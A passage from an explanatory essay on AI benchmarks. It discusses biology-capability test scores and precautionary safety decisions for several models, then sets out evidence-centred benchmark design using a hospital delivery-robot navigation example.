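| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
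| Tacit knowledge | Four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Written answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn only by doing the work, whether Astra passes the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Judging from its scores, Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, which is above the threshold.

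ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI removed the options to make it harder and more realistic. It is the only one of the four tests on which Astra scored below the threshold. The answer format can't fully explain that result, because Astra passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires written answers.

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological capability, and says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Anthropic likewise treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, based partly on the VCT, though it says it can't be sure. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including the experts' trials, to decide whether the model could replace specialists in developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same two conclusions about that model.

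These precautions can be reasonable even though a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose a precaution has downsides of size C and would prevent a harm of size H. It is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above C/H. If the harm would be a thousand times as large as the downsides, any probability above 0.1% is enough. By the same reasoning, a company needs very strong evidence of safety before it removes a safeguard, and a low multiple-choice score is rarely strong enough.

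Testers can no longer use the VCT to clear the leading models, because none of them scores low on it. SecureBio reports that the early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The VCT may still help to clear a much smaller model, if testers can establish that it was answering as well as it could.

### Starting from the claim

Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out for educational tests in 2003, begins with what the tester wants to claim about the examinee. The tester then decides what behaviour would support that claim, and only then which tasks would elicit it. It is tempting to start instead with an existing set of questions and then decide what it measures.

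Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI benchmarks in *ECBD*. They ask designers to start with the intended use, then decide on the ability to test, the pool of questions, the test conditions, the selection of questions and the scoring. Designers have to describe each decision, justify it and provide evidence for the justification.

When Liu and colleagues applied this scheme to three well-known language benchmarks, they found that the designers had described many of their choices but justified few. For example, HELM, a broad benchmark, reused a set of users' yes/no questions to measure several things, including social bias, but its designers didn't explain why those questions would reveal bias. The sample is small, and Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

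As an example of the method, take the claim "this model can navigate a building." Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a robot running on the model can deliver linen without an escort.

| Step | Choice for the navigation test |
|---|---|
| Use | Deciding whether the robot can work without an escort |
| Claim | After one guided tour of a new building, the robot reaches the right room on at least 95% of trips |
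| Supporting behaviour | It arrives, corrects wrong turns, finds a way round obstacles and asks for help when lost |
| Tasks | Deliveries in real buildings, with some doors locked after the tour |
| Conditions | The robot's own cameras, normal time limits and people in the corridors |
| Selection | Short and long routes in several buildings |
| Scoring | Share of successful trips, with separate results for wrong turns and blocked routes |

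The claim also determines how many trips the test needs. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has a less than 5% chance of completing 59 trips in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), so 59 straight successes would be good evidence that the robot meets the standard. But if all 59 trips took place in one building, they would provide little evidence of how the robot performs in other buildings.

A multiple-choice question with a floor plan and four possible routes could be a small part of this test. It could help explain a failure by showing whether the model can read a plan. A low score would rule the robot out only if the job required it to use plans, and many robots could manage with a map they made during the tour. Even a high score would not show whether the robot notices a wrong turn.

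Before accepting a published claim that a model can navigate a building, a reader should look for:

- A definition of navigation that fits the decision at hand. About half of the benchmark papers that Bean, Hafner and colleagues discuss in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* gave no clear definition of what they measured.
- Evidence that the model chose its own moves and saw the results, instead of picking from routes that someone else had drawn.
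- The model's score with the images removed, and with only the answer options, if there were any.
- The number of buildings and trips, a margin of error, and some assurance that the buildings were new to the model.
- A description of the failures. A robot that stops and calls for help on 5% of its trips may suit a hospital, while one that takes the linen into an operating theatre on 5% of its trips will not.
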